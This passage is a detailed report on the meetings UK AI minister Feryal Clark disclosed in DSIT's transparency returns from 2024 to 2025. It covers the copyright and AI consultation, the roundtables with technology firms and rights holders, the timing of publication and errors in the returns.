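# Feryal Clark's disclosed meetings as UK minister for AI, 2024–2025

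## Clark's post and what the meeting returns record

Feryal Clark, the Labour MP for Enfield North, was the UK government's junior minister for artificial intelligence and digital government from July 2024 to September 2025. During that time, Clark's department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), was preparing a law on AI, published a plan for economic growth through AI, and asked the public whether AI developers should be free to train their models on copyright works. Technology companies, publishers, musicians' bodies, unions and charities had reason to want to meet Clark.

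Every UK department publishes a quarterly transparency return, a table of its ministers' meetings with outside organisations. Five of DSIT's returns cover Clark's time in office and contain 111 entries under Clark's name. Each entry is one row of the table, with a date, one or more names, and a line on the meeting's purpose. The entries give little detail, but they are the main public record of whom Clark met.

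### The post and the people around it

Clark took office on Tuesday 9 July 2024, days after Labour won the general election. (The official biography, *Feryal Clark MP*, wrongly gives the day as Wednesday.) The rank, Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State, is the lowest of the three ministerial grades, but the brief was large. The government's page *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State for AI and Digital Government* lists AI regulation, AI opportunities, the AI Security Institute (the state body that tests advanced models), cyber security, digital identity, digital public services and the Intellectual Property Office, the agency for patents, trade marks and copyright. *Feryal Clark appointed Minister with responsibility for IP* (2024), a notice from CITMA, the trade mark attorneys' professional body, called the role "substantially wider" than that of Clark's predecessor, Viscount Camrose.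 One reason is that the new government had moved its central digital teams from the Cabinet Office to DSIT, as UKAuthority's *Feryal Clark takes ministerial role for AI and digital government* reports.

Clark's post was broad, so many of the 111 entries in the returns concern patents, identity checks or cyber security and have little to do with AI policy. A single junior minister was also responsible for regulating AI, for promoting it, and for the copyright system that AI developers wanted to change. The developers and the rights holders (those who own or manage copyright, such as publishers, record companies, authors and their collecting societies) were therefore lobbying the same person.

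Technology companies also lobbied Clark's colleagues. Peter Kyle, the Secretary of State and Clark's superior, met the heads of the large AI companies far more than Clark did. In the first of the five returns, DSIT (2025) recorded a meeting between Kyle and Anthropic on AI regulation in August 2024. In the return for early 2025, it listed Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, all on 10 February. According to Computer Weekly, two other ministers, Chris Bryant and Maggie Jones, were responsible for data protection and telecoms, and for the future digital economy and online safety, respectively. Bryant met the chipmaker Nvidia about AI and telecoms, and Jones met Meta about AI regulation, among other things. Patrick Vallance, the science minister, mostly met drug companies and universities but also talked to Microsoft about AI and science. A company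 missing from Clark's entries may well have met another minister in the department.

Clark left the government in the early September 2025 reshuffle. Kanishka Narayan joined DSIT on 7 September, according to the official biography *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP*, and took over AI and online safety. He became Minister of State for AI in July 2026, when the government abolished DSIT and split the post between the Cabinet Office and a new business and science department.

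### The policies in play

Labour had promised an AI bill that would set binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful AI models. The bill was not introduced while Clark was minister, and Transformer's *Britain's new AI minister actually 'gets' AI* still described it as "forthcoming" when Narayan took over.

The copyright consultation ran from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025. In it, the government favoured a text and data mining exception that would let AI developers copy protected works for training without a licence unless the owner opted out. UK law already had a narrower exception for non-commercial research.

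The AI Opportunities Action Plan, which Kyle launched at University College London on 13 January 2025, made 50 recommendations for growth. They included AI Growth Zones, areas where large data centres would get help with planning permission and power.

### What ministers have to disclose

The Ministerial Code, the prime minister's rulebook for ministers, commits departments to publishing details of ministers' external meetings every quarter. These returns include meetings with media proprietors, editors and senior executives, whatever their purpose. An official should normally attend any discussion of government business, and a minister who ends up discussing it without one, for example at a dinner, should report anything significant to the department. Under Cabinet Office practice, departments publish the returns a quarter in arrears.

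Ministers have to declare only the meetings they hold as ministers, so the returns leave out party, constituency and private meetings. DSIT, for example, corrected one of its files by deleting a meeting between Vallance and the drug company GSK because it "did not take place in a ministerial capacity". Letters, emails and text messages don't count as meetings, so a company can lobby a minister at length in writing without appearing in the returns. The ministers' tables also don't cover their staff. Senior officials have a separate return, while special advisers, the political appointees who work beside a minister, generally declare only their meetings with senior media figures.

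The returns also don't record what anyone said. To find out, a member of the public has to make a freedom of information request, and the results are patchy. In April 2025 someone requested the papers on five meetings from 2024, including a roundtable on AI regulation that Clark attended. DSIT's reply of 5 June, *FOI2025-00300*, gave only part of the material. The annexes on the department's page include readouts of three other meetings, but for the roundtable there is a briefing and no readout.

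### Why the lobbying register does not fill the gap

The UK has a statutory register of lobbyists, under a 2014 Act, but it can't fill all the gaps in the meeting returns because it covers only consultant lobbyists. These are firms or individuals paid to communicate with ministers or the most senior civil servants on a client's behalf. A company's own staff are exempt. If Google hires an agency to speak to a minister, the agency must register and name Google as its client, but Google's own head of public policy can speak to the minister without anyone registering. Most of the companies and trade bodies in Clark's entries had their own policy staff.

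When the Act went through, ministers defended this design by arguing that the returns already showed which companies they met, and that only the clients of hired lobbyists remained hidden. That argument holds if the returns are good. Duncan Hames of Transparency International UK, an anti-corruption group, told the House of Commons Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee that the registrar mainly uses ministers' meeting data to check compliance, so a poor return weakens the register as well. The committee also heard that even a complete register would include only a "tiny, tiny fraction" of those who lobby.

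### The criticism, and how governments answered it

Critics mostly object to vague descriptions of meetings, slow publication, and the lack of one official place to search. *Levelling the playing field* (2025), a study by the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption, concluded that it was "still far too hard" to find out who influences decision-makers. It covered access to six economic departments between January 2019 and June 2024, just before Clark's period begins, but the format of the returns did not change with the government. Clark's returns list a meeting with the messaging company Signal as "To discuss Ai" and one with techUK, the technology industry's trade body, as "Informal catch up".

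Transparency International UK built a search tool for ministerial meetings when the government had not. mySociety's *Opening up government ministers’ meetings with lobbyists* (2023) describes this database, Open Access UK, which then covered almost 90,000 meetings since 2012. The database is useful, but its quality is limited by the tables it draws on.

In a scorecard of promised reforms, Spotlight on Corruption (2024) credited the Conservative government with committing to a central searchable database and to minimum standards for describing meetings. It gave the new Labour government a full tick for neither, and a cross for monthly publication. Labour did tighten the rules on ministers' gifts and hospitality, which the new Ministerial Code moved into a central Cabinet Office register from 5 July 2024 (HM Treasury, 2025), but it did not move meetings there. In July 2026, DSIT was still adding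 a separate file for each quarter to its page on the government's open data portal, and the newest covered January to March.

Omissions are harder to judge than delays because an undeclared meeting does not appear in the returns at all. openDemocracy's *‘No records’ from meetings between top officials and Mandelson’s lobbying firm* reported in 2026 that the government had failed to declare a meeting between top civil servants and clients of the lobbying firm Global Counsel. That case concerned officials, and nothing comparable has come to light about Clark. Still, the count of 111 includes only the meetings DSIT declared, so the true number could be higher.

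### Five files and their dates

| Quarter | Clark's entries | First publication | Days after quarter's end | Date on current file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 11 | 30 January 2025 | 122 | 30 January 2025 |
| October–December 2024 | 28 | 27 March 2025 (probable) | 86 | 27 March 2025 |
| January–March 2025 | 34 | 26 June 2025 | 87 | 5 August 2025 |
| April–June 2025 | 32 | 25 September 2025 (probable) | 87 | 25 September 2025 |
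| July–September 2025 | 6 | 16 December 2025 | 77 | 16 December 2025 |

The final quarter is small because Clark's last entry is for 21 July; there is nothing for August or the days before the reshuffle.

The date on a file can be the date of a revision, but only the 5 August file was certainly revised. DSIT first published it on 26 June, and all the changes it lists concern Vallance. The web page for July to September 2024 has a line giving the date 28 November 2024. This looks like a leftover, because DSIT (2024) put that date on the previous quarter's file, and DSIT and the Treasury both published their July to September returns on 30 January.

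The evidence for October to December 2024 is circumstantial but good. On 27 March 2025, DSIT published the special advisers' return for that quarter and the Cabinet Office (2025) first published its own ministers' meetings. UKTN's *DSIT officials met with Google, Anthropic to discuss AI in public services* (2025), a trade news story from the same day, described the department's disclosures on its officials as "filed this week". There is less evidence for the September date, mainly that DSIT gave the travel file for the same quarter the same date.

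DSIT's record is not bad by Whitehall standards. After a late start, it published each return within three months, whereas the business department published its October to December return on 19 May and was still adding missing attendees in October (DBT, 2025). But if 27 March was the first publication date, the six of Clark's entries for October to December 2024 that mention copyright and AI in their purpose became public a month after the copyright consultation closed. Clark held roundtables with rights holders and technology companies in February 2025, while the consultation was open, but they were not disclosed until four months after it closed. Someone drafting a response could therefore have looked up only Clark's copyright meetings of September 2024, which were available from 30 January. DSIT broke no rule, but a quarterly return published a quarter late will almost always come out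 too late for a ten-week consultation.

### Errors in the tables

The returns also contain plain mistakes. Some are harmless, such as the two rows for other ministers that are dated 2025 in the October to December 2024 file, or the four Bryant rows that are duplicated a year later. Others affect how one reads Clark's entries.

One problem is that some of the dates look wrong. DSIT dated a meeting with Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, to Saturday 16 November 2024 and a copyright roundtable with the Alliance for IP, a rights holders' coalition, to Sunday 17 November. Ministers do work at weekends, but a Sunday roundtable would be unusual. In the return for April to June 2025, DSIT very likely entered the wrong month for an investor roundtable. It gave the date as 9 May, but the row sits with the entries for 9 June, and six of the companies listed, including Nvidia and CoreWeave, also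 attended a roundtable with Clark on 10 June.

The returns also appear to swap the purposes of two meetings. The entry for two Guardian Media Group executives on 12 November 2024 gives the purpose as a roundtable on "generative AI product safety". The adjacent row, for a roundtable on generative AI product safety in schools and colleges, gives the purpose as "To discuss Ai discussion". The apparent swap matters because Guardian Media Group is a rights holder, and it would have been discussing AI in general, rather than classroom software, a month before the copyright consultation opened.

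Some entries list people without their organisations. One, for a meeting on the intellectual property system on 21 October 2024, gives ten names. Another for the same day and purpose reads only "Attornys and Industry Roundtable" and may record the same meeting. The entry for the copyright roundtable of 10 March 2025 names three MPs and seventeen other people. Some of them can be identified from other rows, which list Anna Bateson as chief executive of Guardian Media Group and David Dinsmore as chief operating officer of News UK. Five entries name nobody and only describe the event.

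Three of Clark's entries, for 4 September 2024, 1 April 2025 and 9 June 2025, have an empty name cell in the text of the web tables. The missing name is probably "Google". The purpose of the September entry mentions hearing from Google's UK public policy lead. Across all ministers, the five files have twelve such blanks, four of them with purposes that mention Google. No row gives "Google" alone as the name, although the company met DSIT often. The fault may be in the web version and not in DSIT's own spreadsheets. Until someone checks the original CSV files, "Google" is an inference, and it is weaker for the April and June entries, whose purposes mention only AI skills and AI infrastructure.

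### The counting rule

In this report, each row of the returns counts as one entry, however many organisations it names. An entry that names one outside organisation is a sole meeting, and an entry in which several organisations met Clark together is a roundtable. Each organisation's total is the number of entries that name it. Google and Google DeepMind count as one company, as do Amazon and Amazon Web Services.

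The total of 111 includes the three blank entries, but figures for Google exclude them and list them separately as probable. People without a stated employer do not count towards any organisation's total. Dates appear as printed, with a warning where they look wrong. Rows that may record the same event count separately. For example, eight entries for 9 January 2025 share the purpose of discussing the Action Plan, and the table does not show whether they were one conversation or eight. Rows under other ministers are excluded because a joint meeting can appear once for each minister present, and not always in the same form. For example, Clark's rows for the copyright roundtables of 17 September 2024 list OpenAI with the technology companies, while Bryant's rows for the same day list it with the rights holders.

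## July to December 2024: AI regulation and the approach to the copyright consultation

Clark's disclosures for 2024 contain 39 entries, the first dated 14 August, five weeks after she took office. Eight concern copyright and AI, and another eight concern other parts of the intellectual property system. Most of the rest are meetings with a single company, trade body or academic, usually about AI.

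### The AI regulation roundtable

The meeting of 14 August was a roundtable on the government's planned AI law, which Kyle also attended. Six days earlier, the *Data Policy Digest* (2024), a newsletter from the campaign group Connected by Data, had quoted a government promise that the proposals would be "highly targeted", with no new rules for those who only use AI. The government had also promised to consult industry, academics and civil society.

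DSIT listed 19 names for the roundtable. Seven were AI companies: Google, Google DeepMind, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Hugging Face, which runs a site for sharing open models. Two regulators attended, the Competition and Markets Authority and Ofcom, the communications regulator. Eight were research or civil-society organisations: the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Alan Turing Institute, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the think tanks Demos and the Center for American Progress, and the universities of Oxford and Southampton. The other two were the Startup Coalition, which lobbies for young technology companies, and 11KBW, a barristers' chambers.

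This was the most varied group Clark met in her first six months. The list includes no trade unions or creative-industry bodies. OpenAI is not listed either, although the planned law would have covered companies like it.

The public knows little about what anyone said. DSIT released only a briefing, which officials write beforehand, so it can't show what the companies asked for. A readout may still exist, because DSIT's *Response* (2025) to the freedom of information request introduces its list of documents with the word "including". The department withheld material on the five meetings in the request, citing national security, international relations, personal data and commercial interests, among other grounds. Ten months after the roundtable, it also argued that ministers and companies need a "safe space" to develop policy, because the discussions on AI were "still in progress". DSIT did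 not specify which grounds applied to which meeting.

On 10 December, Clark told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that the government had discussed the AI bill with stakeholders and civil society "at a number of round tables" (*Scaling up*, 2024). Only the August roundtable is listed under Clark's name, apart from two in September on copyright whose stated purpose also mentions AI regulation. Officials or other ministers may have held more.

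### Investors and technology companies

On 15 August Clark met technology investors to discuss AI. The entry lists 14 names without commas, among them the venture capital firms Balderton, Index Ventures, Sequoia and Lightspeed, and the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI and is not an investment firm, also attended. Kyle had met CoreWeave two days earlier about the AI Opportunities Action Plan.

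On 20 August, Clark made two visits about AI in use. The one at Stanley Handling covered wearable devices for workplace safety, and the one with Deep Planet and the Rathfinny wine estate covered farming applications.

Four sole meetings followed in early September. The first, on 4 September, covered the government's plans for economic growth. The return gives no name for it, but it was probably with Google. The next day Clark met Cisco, the network equipment maker, to discuss its work and government technology policy. On 9 September she met Scale AI, an American company that supplies training data to AI developers, about its UK investment and new London headquarters. She also met the trade body techUK that day to discuss how it could help the government on AI, digital identity and cyber security.

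Clark had similar meetings with technology companies in the autumn. She met Amazon Web Services on 15 October in Italy, during a G7 meeting on technology, and Signal on 7 November. The entry for Mozilla, dated 16 November, mentions open-source AI. She met the French AI developer Mistral on 4 December to discuss the "UK AI policy environment" and Mistral's plans, and the software company Oracle on 11 December to discuss AI adoption. On the same day she met Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and a Microsoft director. Kyle's entry for Hoffman gives the same date and purpose, so the two ministers probably met him together.

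None of these one-to-one meetings has AI regulation as its stated purpose. Mistral's and Hoffman's entries mention AI policy, which could well include regulation, and Signal's is too vague to rule it out. Officials mostly listed investment, adoption and opportunity as the reasons for AI companies' one-to-one meetings with Clark.

A few entries related more to other parts of Clark's brief. On 18 September she heard findings from Curia, a policy research body, on using British research for growth, with IBM, Accenture and Bosch among those present. In October she gave a speech to participants in the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a competition for tackling bias in AI. In December she met Yoti, a digital identity company, and techUK's Public Services Board.

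### Three meetings on AI safety

Three entries list AI safety as the purpose, and each names a person but not their employer. Nigel Shadbolt, whom Clark met on 5 December, is an Oxford computer scientist and chair of the Open Data Institute. Neil Lawrence, listed for 17 December, is a professor of machine learning at Cambridge who used to work for Amazon. Rosamund Powell, listed for 26 November, is probably the researcher of that name at the Alan Turing Institute.

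The recorded conversations about AI safety were with researchers, and no 2024 entry shows Clark discussing the subject with an AI company. A roundtable on generative AI in schools, apparently held on 27 November, covered product safety, but its entry lists no attendees. Five days after the Shadbolt meeting, Clark told the Lords committee that the country had spent several years on AI safety while "possibly not spending enough time on the opportunities".

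### Patents, trade marks and Apple

Seven entries between October and early December are for meetings to discuss the UK's intellectual property system. Five are with the World Intellectual Property Organization (the UN agency for the field), the International Trademark Association, the Alliance for IP, and Ericsson and Apple, both on 14 November. The other two are dated 21 October and may record the same roundtable. An eighth entry, for 28 November, is about intellectual property finance.

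Clark's meeting with Apple was probably about patents, not AI and copyright. She met Apple and Ericsson separately on the same day. Ericsson owns many patents on mobile network technology, and phone makers such as Apple need licences for patents of that kind. The disclosed purpose is too vague to confirm this.

### The two copyright roundtables

On 17 September Clark and Bryant, who was also minister for the creative industries at the culture department, held two roundtables on copyright and AI.

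One meeting was for the technology side. Clark's entry lists Microsoft, Google with Google DeepMind, Amazon, OpenAI, BT, RELX, Human Native AI, ClimateNode, techUK, the Startup Coalition, the IP Federation (which represents companies with large patent holdings) and The Entrepreneurs Network (a think tank). These twelve did not all want the same thing. RELX publishes scientific journals and legal databases, so it owns a lot of copyright material. Human Native AI was a start-up that brokered licences between rights holders and AI developers, and a broad exception to copyright would have hurt its business.

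The other was for 14 rights-holder bodies:

- umbrella groups: the Alliance for IP, the British Copyright Council and the Creators' Rights Alliance
- music: UK Music, the Council of Music Makers, PRS for Music, the Music Publishers Association and the British Phonographic Industry
- publishing, writing and photography: the Publishers Association, the News Media Association, the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society and the Association of Photographers
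- unions: Equity, for performers, and the National Union of Journalists

All 14 organisations at this roundtable represent members, and no record company, newspaper or publisher attended in its own name. The largest technology companies, by contrast, appear individually in the disclosures, and techUK also represented them.

The order of the names suggests that a clerical error put OpenAI with the rights holders in Bryant's rows. OpenAI comes last in Clark's technology list and first in Bryant's list of rights holders, just before the Alliance for IP. Officials may have split one long list in two, after OpenAI for Clark's entries and before it for Bryant's. OpenAI is much more likely to have attended the meeting with Microsoft and Google than the one with the musicians' bodies.

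### What the rights holders asked for

The British Copyright Council (2024), which represents creators' and rights holders' organisations, wrote to Clark on 25 October to thank her for the September meeting and make recommendations.

The Council's main request was that the government rule out any new copyright exception and any extension of an existing one. It rejected the EU's opt-out model, which it said creates "unnecessary ambiguity and complexity" for both sides. It wanted permission to be required before use, and stronger enforcement and penalties.

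Much of the letter was about transparency. The Council wanted developers to keep detailed records of the works they scraped and used at each stage of training, including where the data came from, how they collected it and when they accessed it. It also wanted them to label or watermark what their models produce, with links to the human sources. Any AI service on the UK market would have to comply with UK copyright law, wherever its developer had trained it. The Council thought no existing regulator was ready to enforce these rules. It suggested new powers for the Intellectual Property Office or the Information Commissioner's Office, and reported that its members increasingly favoured a new AI regulator.

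### November and December

Copyright next appears in the entries for mid-November, when Clark met the Alliance for IP (dated Sunday 17 November), then Mumsnet and Meta on the 18th. Mumsnet is a parents' website with a large archive of users' posts, which is the sort of text AI developers collect. Meta was the only AI developer listed as meeting Clark alone in 2024 in an entry that mentions copyright. Guardian Media Group may also have raised copyright when it met Clark on 12 November, but the purpose listed for that meeting seems to belong to another one.

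On 2 December Clark met the News Media Association, which represents news publishers, about AI training and copyright. The next day, in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to a parliamentary question, Clark (2024) said that the government wanted "to take the time to hear stakeholder views".

By then the proposals were well advanced. Clark told the Lords committee on 10 December that copyright was one of the first things the two ministers had worked on, and that after months of engagement they had "developed a number of measures" to put out for consultation. Bryant promised publication "soon, if not very soon", noting that some peers wanted to write copyright changes into a data bill. The same day, a minister assured the creative industries that "no decision has yet been made" (Krupa, 2024, *'No decision made yet' on UK AI copyright rules, minister says*). Nothing was final, but a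 week later the government published a preferred option.

Bryant also gave the Lords committee a rare account of what AI companies had been telling ministers. The companies "have no legal certainty at the moment" about operating in the UK, he said, "as so many of them have told us". This was also the government's main argument for changing the law. Many rights holders disagreed, saying the law was clear and developers were breaking it.

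### What the consultation proposed

The consultation opened at 10:30 on 17 December. The UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) described four options and gave reasons for rejecting three of them. It said that leaving the law alone would prolong the uncertainty. Requiring a licence in every case, even for companies that train models abroad and sell them in the UK, would make the country less competitive and might keep some of the best models out. A broad exception with few or no conditions would leave rights holders without control or payment.

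The government preferred the fourth option, a text and data mining exception with an opt-out. It would cover any work a developer could lawfully access, such as a public web page or a journal it subscribed to. Rights holders could opt out in an agreed machine-readable form, after which copying their work without a licence would be infringement. Developers would also have to disclose more about their training material.

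In the document, the government acknowledged difficulties with the proposal. The most common opt-out tool, robots.txt, is a file that website owners use to ask automated crawlers to stay away. It applies to a whole site rather than to a single song or photograph, and a publisher can't use it to allow search indexing while refusing AI training. An opt-out attached to one copy of a work might not cover copies elsewhere online. The government admitted it was unclear how far the EU's similar rule had increased licensing. It promised not to introduce the exception without working opt-outs and transparency measures.

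The British Copyright Council asked Clark in October to reject the EU approach, but in December her department proposed a version of it. The Council got more of what it wanted on transparency, which the government made a condition of the whole package, and the consultation also raised the labelling of AI output. The Council had also demanded that models trained abroad comply with UK law, but this was part of the option to require licensing in all cases, which the government argued against.

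### The day of the launch

DSIT's return lists two meetings Clark held on copyright on 17 December, one with techUK and one with the Startup Coalition, both of which had attended the technology roundtable in September. It gives the same purpose for each, "To discuss the issue of Copyright and AI", but no times. The meetings could have been previews before the consultation was published at 10:30, which would have given the two bodies a real but short advantage, or routine briefings afterwards. The return does not record what anyone said.

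Clark's disclosed meetings for that day include none with a rights-holder body. Bryant may have spoken to some, but any meetings he held for the culture department would be in that department's returns.

Bryant (2024) announced the consultation in a written statement to the Commons. He promised AI developers a "clear and simple legal basis" for access to large volumes of data, and rights holders a way to keep control and secure payment, but conceded that this combination depends on a workable technical system for opting out (UK Parliament, *AI and Copyright Consultation*, 2024). Clark and Bryant also signed a letter about the consultation to the Commons Culture, Media and Sport Committee, dated the same day as the statement. The committee published it on 7 January 2025 as *Letter from Sir Chris Bryant MP* (Bryant and Clark, 2025).

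Bryant made an oral statement on 18 December, and MPs responded. Parallel Parliament's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a copy of the official record, shows that the Conservative spokesman Ben Spencer accused the government of having "already picked one side". Victoria Collins, for the Liberal Democrats, said that there was "no uncertainty in existing law" and that companies had to license what they trained on. Bryant denied taking sides and said that the exception, the opt-out and the transparency rules depended on one another. He said he had tried over the weekend to find out how a musician or artist would opt out, and had found it "phenomenally difficult and complicated".

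Spencer also asked how often Bryant had met each side. Bryant answered that the two ministers had met many organisations, that the list would appear in the transparency returns, and that the number "must run to dozens if not hundreds". Clark's eight copyright entries name 28 organisations, so "dozens" is fair for Clark alone, but "hundreds" would require many more meetings by Bryant. Of the 28, 15 either attended the rights-holder roundtable or, like Mumsnet, had their own content to protect, and 13 were on the technology side. Six of the copyright entries name a single organisation, and three of those were with each side. Clark held these meetings before publishing a proposal that one side had asked the government to rule out.

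## January to September 2025: the open consultation, the Action Plan and data centres

Clark's disclosures for 2025 contain 72 entries, from 6 January to 21 July. Four entries for January to March concern copyright and AI, compared with one for April to June. Over the same two quarters, entries on AI infrastructure, mostly data centres, rose from one to seven.

### The days before the Action Plan

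The government launched the AI Opportunities Action Plan on Monday 13 January. Clark has nine entries about it for the previous Thursday and Friday. On 9 January she discussed it with Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, and Darktrace, a British cyber security company. The other entries about the plan that day are for techUK, the Startup Coalition, the Alan Turing Institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute, and the think tanks Demos and the Tony Blair Institute. The ninth entry, on 10 January, is for the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions. A separate entry for RELX on 9 January concerns copyright.

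Kyle had already discussed the plan with larger companies that week. DSIT listed his meetings with Anthropic, Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD on 6 January, Google on the 7th, and Amazon Web Services and the British data-centre company Nscale on the 8th. Most of Clark's meetings were with trade bodies, think tanks and research institutes.

By then it was very late to change the plan. Kyle had told Parliament the previous July, in the statement *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2024), that he had asked the technology entrepreneur Matt Clifford to write it and deliver recommendations by September. When an MP later asked whether DSIT had edited Clifford's text, Clark replied that it was an independent report and that Clifford had "regularly updated ministers on progress" before submitting it. That doesn't quite answer the question, but it does mean ministers had known for some time what was coming.

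The government published its own response alongside the plan, and some of its wording may still have been undecided on 9 January. More likely, Clark was briefing organisations whose reaction would matter on the Monday. Some of Kyle's meetings may also have been to prepare for the launch. Nscale was one of three companies whose combined £14 billion of investment accompanied the plan, as Horton reported in *UK government promises to revolutionise public services through AI* (2025). Any of the nine organisations could have influenced the plan earlier through Clifford, but any conversations with him would not appear under Clark's name.

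The contacts of 9 January may also have been brief. Clark met the Ada Lovelace Institute again on 15 January, and DSIT described that meeting as "introductory", although the institute had already attended the AI regulation roundtable in August. She also met the Tony Blair Institute again that day to discuss future AI trends.

### The two February roundtables

Apart from the two meetings on launch day, RELX was the only organisation to meet Clark alone about copyright and AI while the consultation was open. It also attended the technology roundtable in September and another in February, so it discussed the subject with her three times in under five months. RELX is a publisher that also develops AI products, so it had interests on both sides.

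On 4 February Clark met 20 rights-holder bodies. Twelve had attended the September roundtable, including UK Music, the Publishers Association, the News Media Association and the British Copyright Council. Equity and the Council of Music Makers attended in September but were not listed in February. Of the eight newcomers, four sell or manage licences for rights holders: the Copyright Licensing Agency, Publishers' Licensing Services, NLA Media and the Design and Artists Copyright Society. The government's preferred exception threatened income that these four hoped to collect. The other four represent musicians, recording artists, television producers and video-game companies.

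The next day Clark met 14 organisations from the technology side:

- AI developers and large technology companies: OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Adobe
- other companies: RELX, Human Native AI and Spawning AI
- trade bodies and a think tank: techUK, the Startup Coalition, the IP Federation and The Entrepreneurs Network

Ten of these had attended in September. The new names were Meta, IBM, Adobe and Spawning AI, which makes tools for keeping creative work out of AI training. Spawning AI stood to gain from a law that relied on opt-outs. Anthropic is on neither of Clark's technology lists.

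As in September, Clark met the two sides separately, and only the technology side included individual companies. The 20 organisations she met on 4 February all represent members or clients, while ten of the 14 she met on 5 February are individual technology companies.

Two Commons committees heard evidence on AI and copyright on 4 February. The House of Commons' *Oral evidence* (2025) lists Vinous Ali of the Startup Coalition and James Smith of Human Native AI among the witnesses. Their organisations met Clark the following day. Parliament publishes transcripts of such hearings, but the public record of the meeting with Clark contains only a list of names and the words "To discuss the issue of Copyright and AI".

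Officials met both sides far more often than Clark did. In a written answer of 17 March, Vallance gave a best estimate of the number of meetings on copyright and AI involving officials from DSIT, the Intellectual Property Office and the culture department. In October and November 2024, officials had 20 meetings with the creative industries and nine with AI companies. From December to February, they had 21 with the creative industries, 25 with AI companies and 13 with both. The AI companies' share rose around the time the government published its proposal. A meeting with one company counts the same as a meeting with twenty bodies, so the figures are at best a rough guide to access. Officials don't routinely publish minutes of these meetings.

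### The March roundtable and the letter to MPs

Kyle and Clark held a roundtable on AI and copyright with the creative industries on 10 March, two weeks after the consultation closed. DSIT listed three MPs and 17 other people by name only.

Several others besides Anna Bateson of Guardian Media Group and David Dinsmore of News UK are easy to identify. PICTFOR's *Event report* on an earlier parliamentary meeting lists Sophie Jones as chief strategy officer of the British Phonographic Industry. Other names match the heads of trade bodies and collecting societies: Tom Kiehl of UK Music, Dan Guthrie of the Alliance for IP, Christian Zimmermann of the Design and Artists Copyright Society, and Sajeeda Merali of the Professional Publishers Association. Geoff Taylor probably worked for Sony Music, Simon Dowson-Collins for HarperCollins, Matt Rogerson for the Financial Times and Martin Baker for Channel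 4. The remaining six are harder to identify.

Newspaper groups, and probably a record company and a book publisher, therefore put their case on copyright to Clark directly. But a search of the return for "News UK" or "Guardian" would not find this meeting. One of the MPs, James Frith, had sat on the committee that questioned witnesses on 4 February.

Kyle seems to have had a larger role than Clark in the March roundtable. In *Copyright*, a parliamentary answer, Clark (2025) described it as "held by the Secretary of State" and did not mention attending.

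Eleven days after the roundtable, Kyle and the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, wrote to the chairs of the two Commons committees. As evidence that they were listening, they cited ministers' meetings with both sectors "before and throughout the consultation period", including roundtables chaired by Bryant and Clark (Kyle and Nandy, 2025). They said they had not decided the final policy, and repeated the promise not to introduce an exception without working opt-outs. Officials were planning working groups on transparency, technical solutions and standards. The letter gives no dates or attendees for the roundtables. DSIT has no copyright entry for Bryant that quarter, probably because he attended as a culture minister.

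MPs who asked about ministers' meetings received little detail. One asked for the dates of Kyle's copyright meetings with companies and creators since July 2024. On 4 April, Clark replied that ministers' meetings "are published through quarterly transparency reports". The report listing the February and March roundtables came out on 26 June.

### Kyle takes over copyright

Clark's last disclosed meeting on copyright was with Adobe on 22 April. Adobe sells software to designers and photographers, and also develops AI that generates images. Kyle had met the company six days earlier, and his entry lists "updated copyright legislation" along with several other subjects.

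By then Kyle was handling most of the department's disclosed meetings on copyright. DSIT listed a roundtable with more than a dozen newspaper publishers on 7 April and a meeting with Björn Ulvaeus, the ABBA songwriter, on 28 April. Clark attended neither, according to the return.

That spring, peers pressed the government to amend the Data (Use and Access) Bill so that AI developers would have to disclose their training data. The bill passed on 11 June without that amendment. PYMNTS's *UK Data Bill (Finally) Passes, But Battle Over Copyright and AI Transparency* (2025) counts five successive government defeats in the House of Lords before then. The bill became law on 19 June (Linkomies, *Data (Use and Access) Bill 2025 becomes law*, 2025). In place of the disclosure requirement, the government had to publish an economic impact assessment and a report on copyright and AI within nine months,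 according to Hogan Lovells' *UK Data Use and Access Bill copyright clauses finally agreed* (2025).

Clark's only entries that mention the bill are for meetings about digital identity with the campaign group Sex Matters and the charity Women's Aid on 16 January. On 12 May, AI founders, investors and academics signed the Entrepreneurs Network's *Open letter on the Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2025), which asked Kyle to urge Parliament to reject the copyright amendments. A week later techUK (2025) restated its concerns about the amendments in a letter to Kyle, copied to Bryant but not to Clark. It met Kyle the next day, and the stated purpose included AI and copyright. Both organisations had attended Clark's February roundtable, along with several rights-holder bodies that wanted the amendments passed. One of these, the Music Publishers Association, was "deeply disappointed" by the result.

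### The July working groups

Nandy had planned to hold roundtables with Kyle once the bill had passed, according to TVBEurope's *UK government pledges to find a way forward for AI*. Clark had a small part in announcing them. On 14 July, Clark (2025) told an MP in *Databases* that the government was still finalising plans for expert working groups on copyright and AI. Two days later, Kyle and Nandy chaired the first meeting, which the UK government's *Creative and AI sectors kick-off next steps in finding solutions to AI* presented as the groups' launch.

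OpenAI, Meta and Amazon attended the first meeting on 16 July, along with Sony Music, the Guardian and the main rights-holder bodies. Google and Microsoft attended a second on 23 July, and Anthropic a third on 16 September. These meetings brought technology companies and rights holders together, which Clark's roundtables had not done. DSIT (2025) listed the first two under Kyle and the third under his successor, Liz Kendall. It listed none under Clark, who had left the government by September.

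The government has published two conflicting lists of who attended. DSIT's return lists Nvidia, Disney, the Royal Society and three other bodies at the first meeting. The UK government's *Copyright and AI technical working group* (2025) lists all six at the third, along with Apple, which the return omits entirely. The two documents would therefore give different counts of companies' access to ministers.

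The working groups started later. The government's progress statement of December 2025 describes four specialist groups, on technical standards, transparency, licensing and wider support for creatives, and the first of them met on 24 November.

### From copyright to data centres

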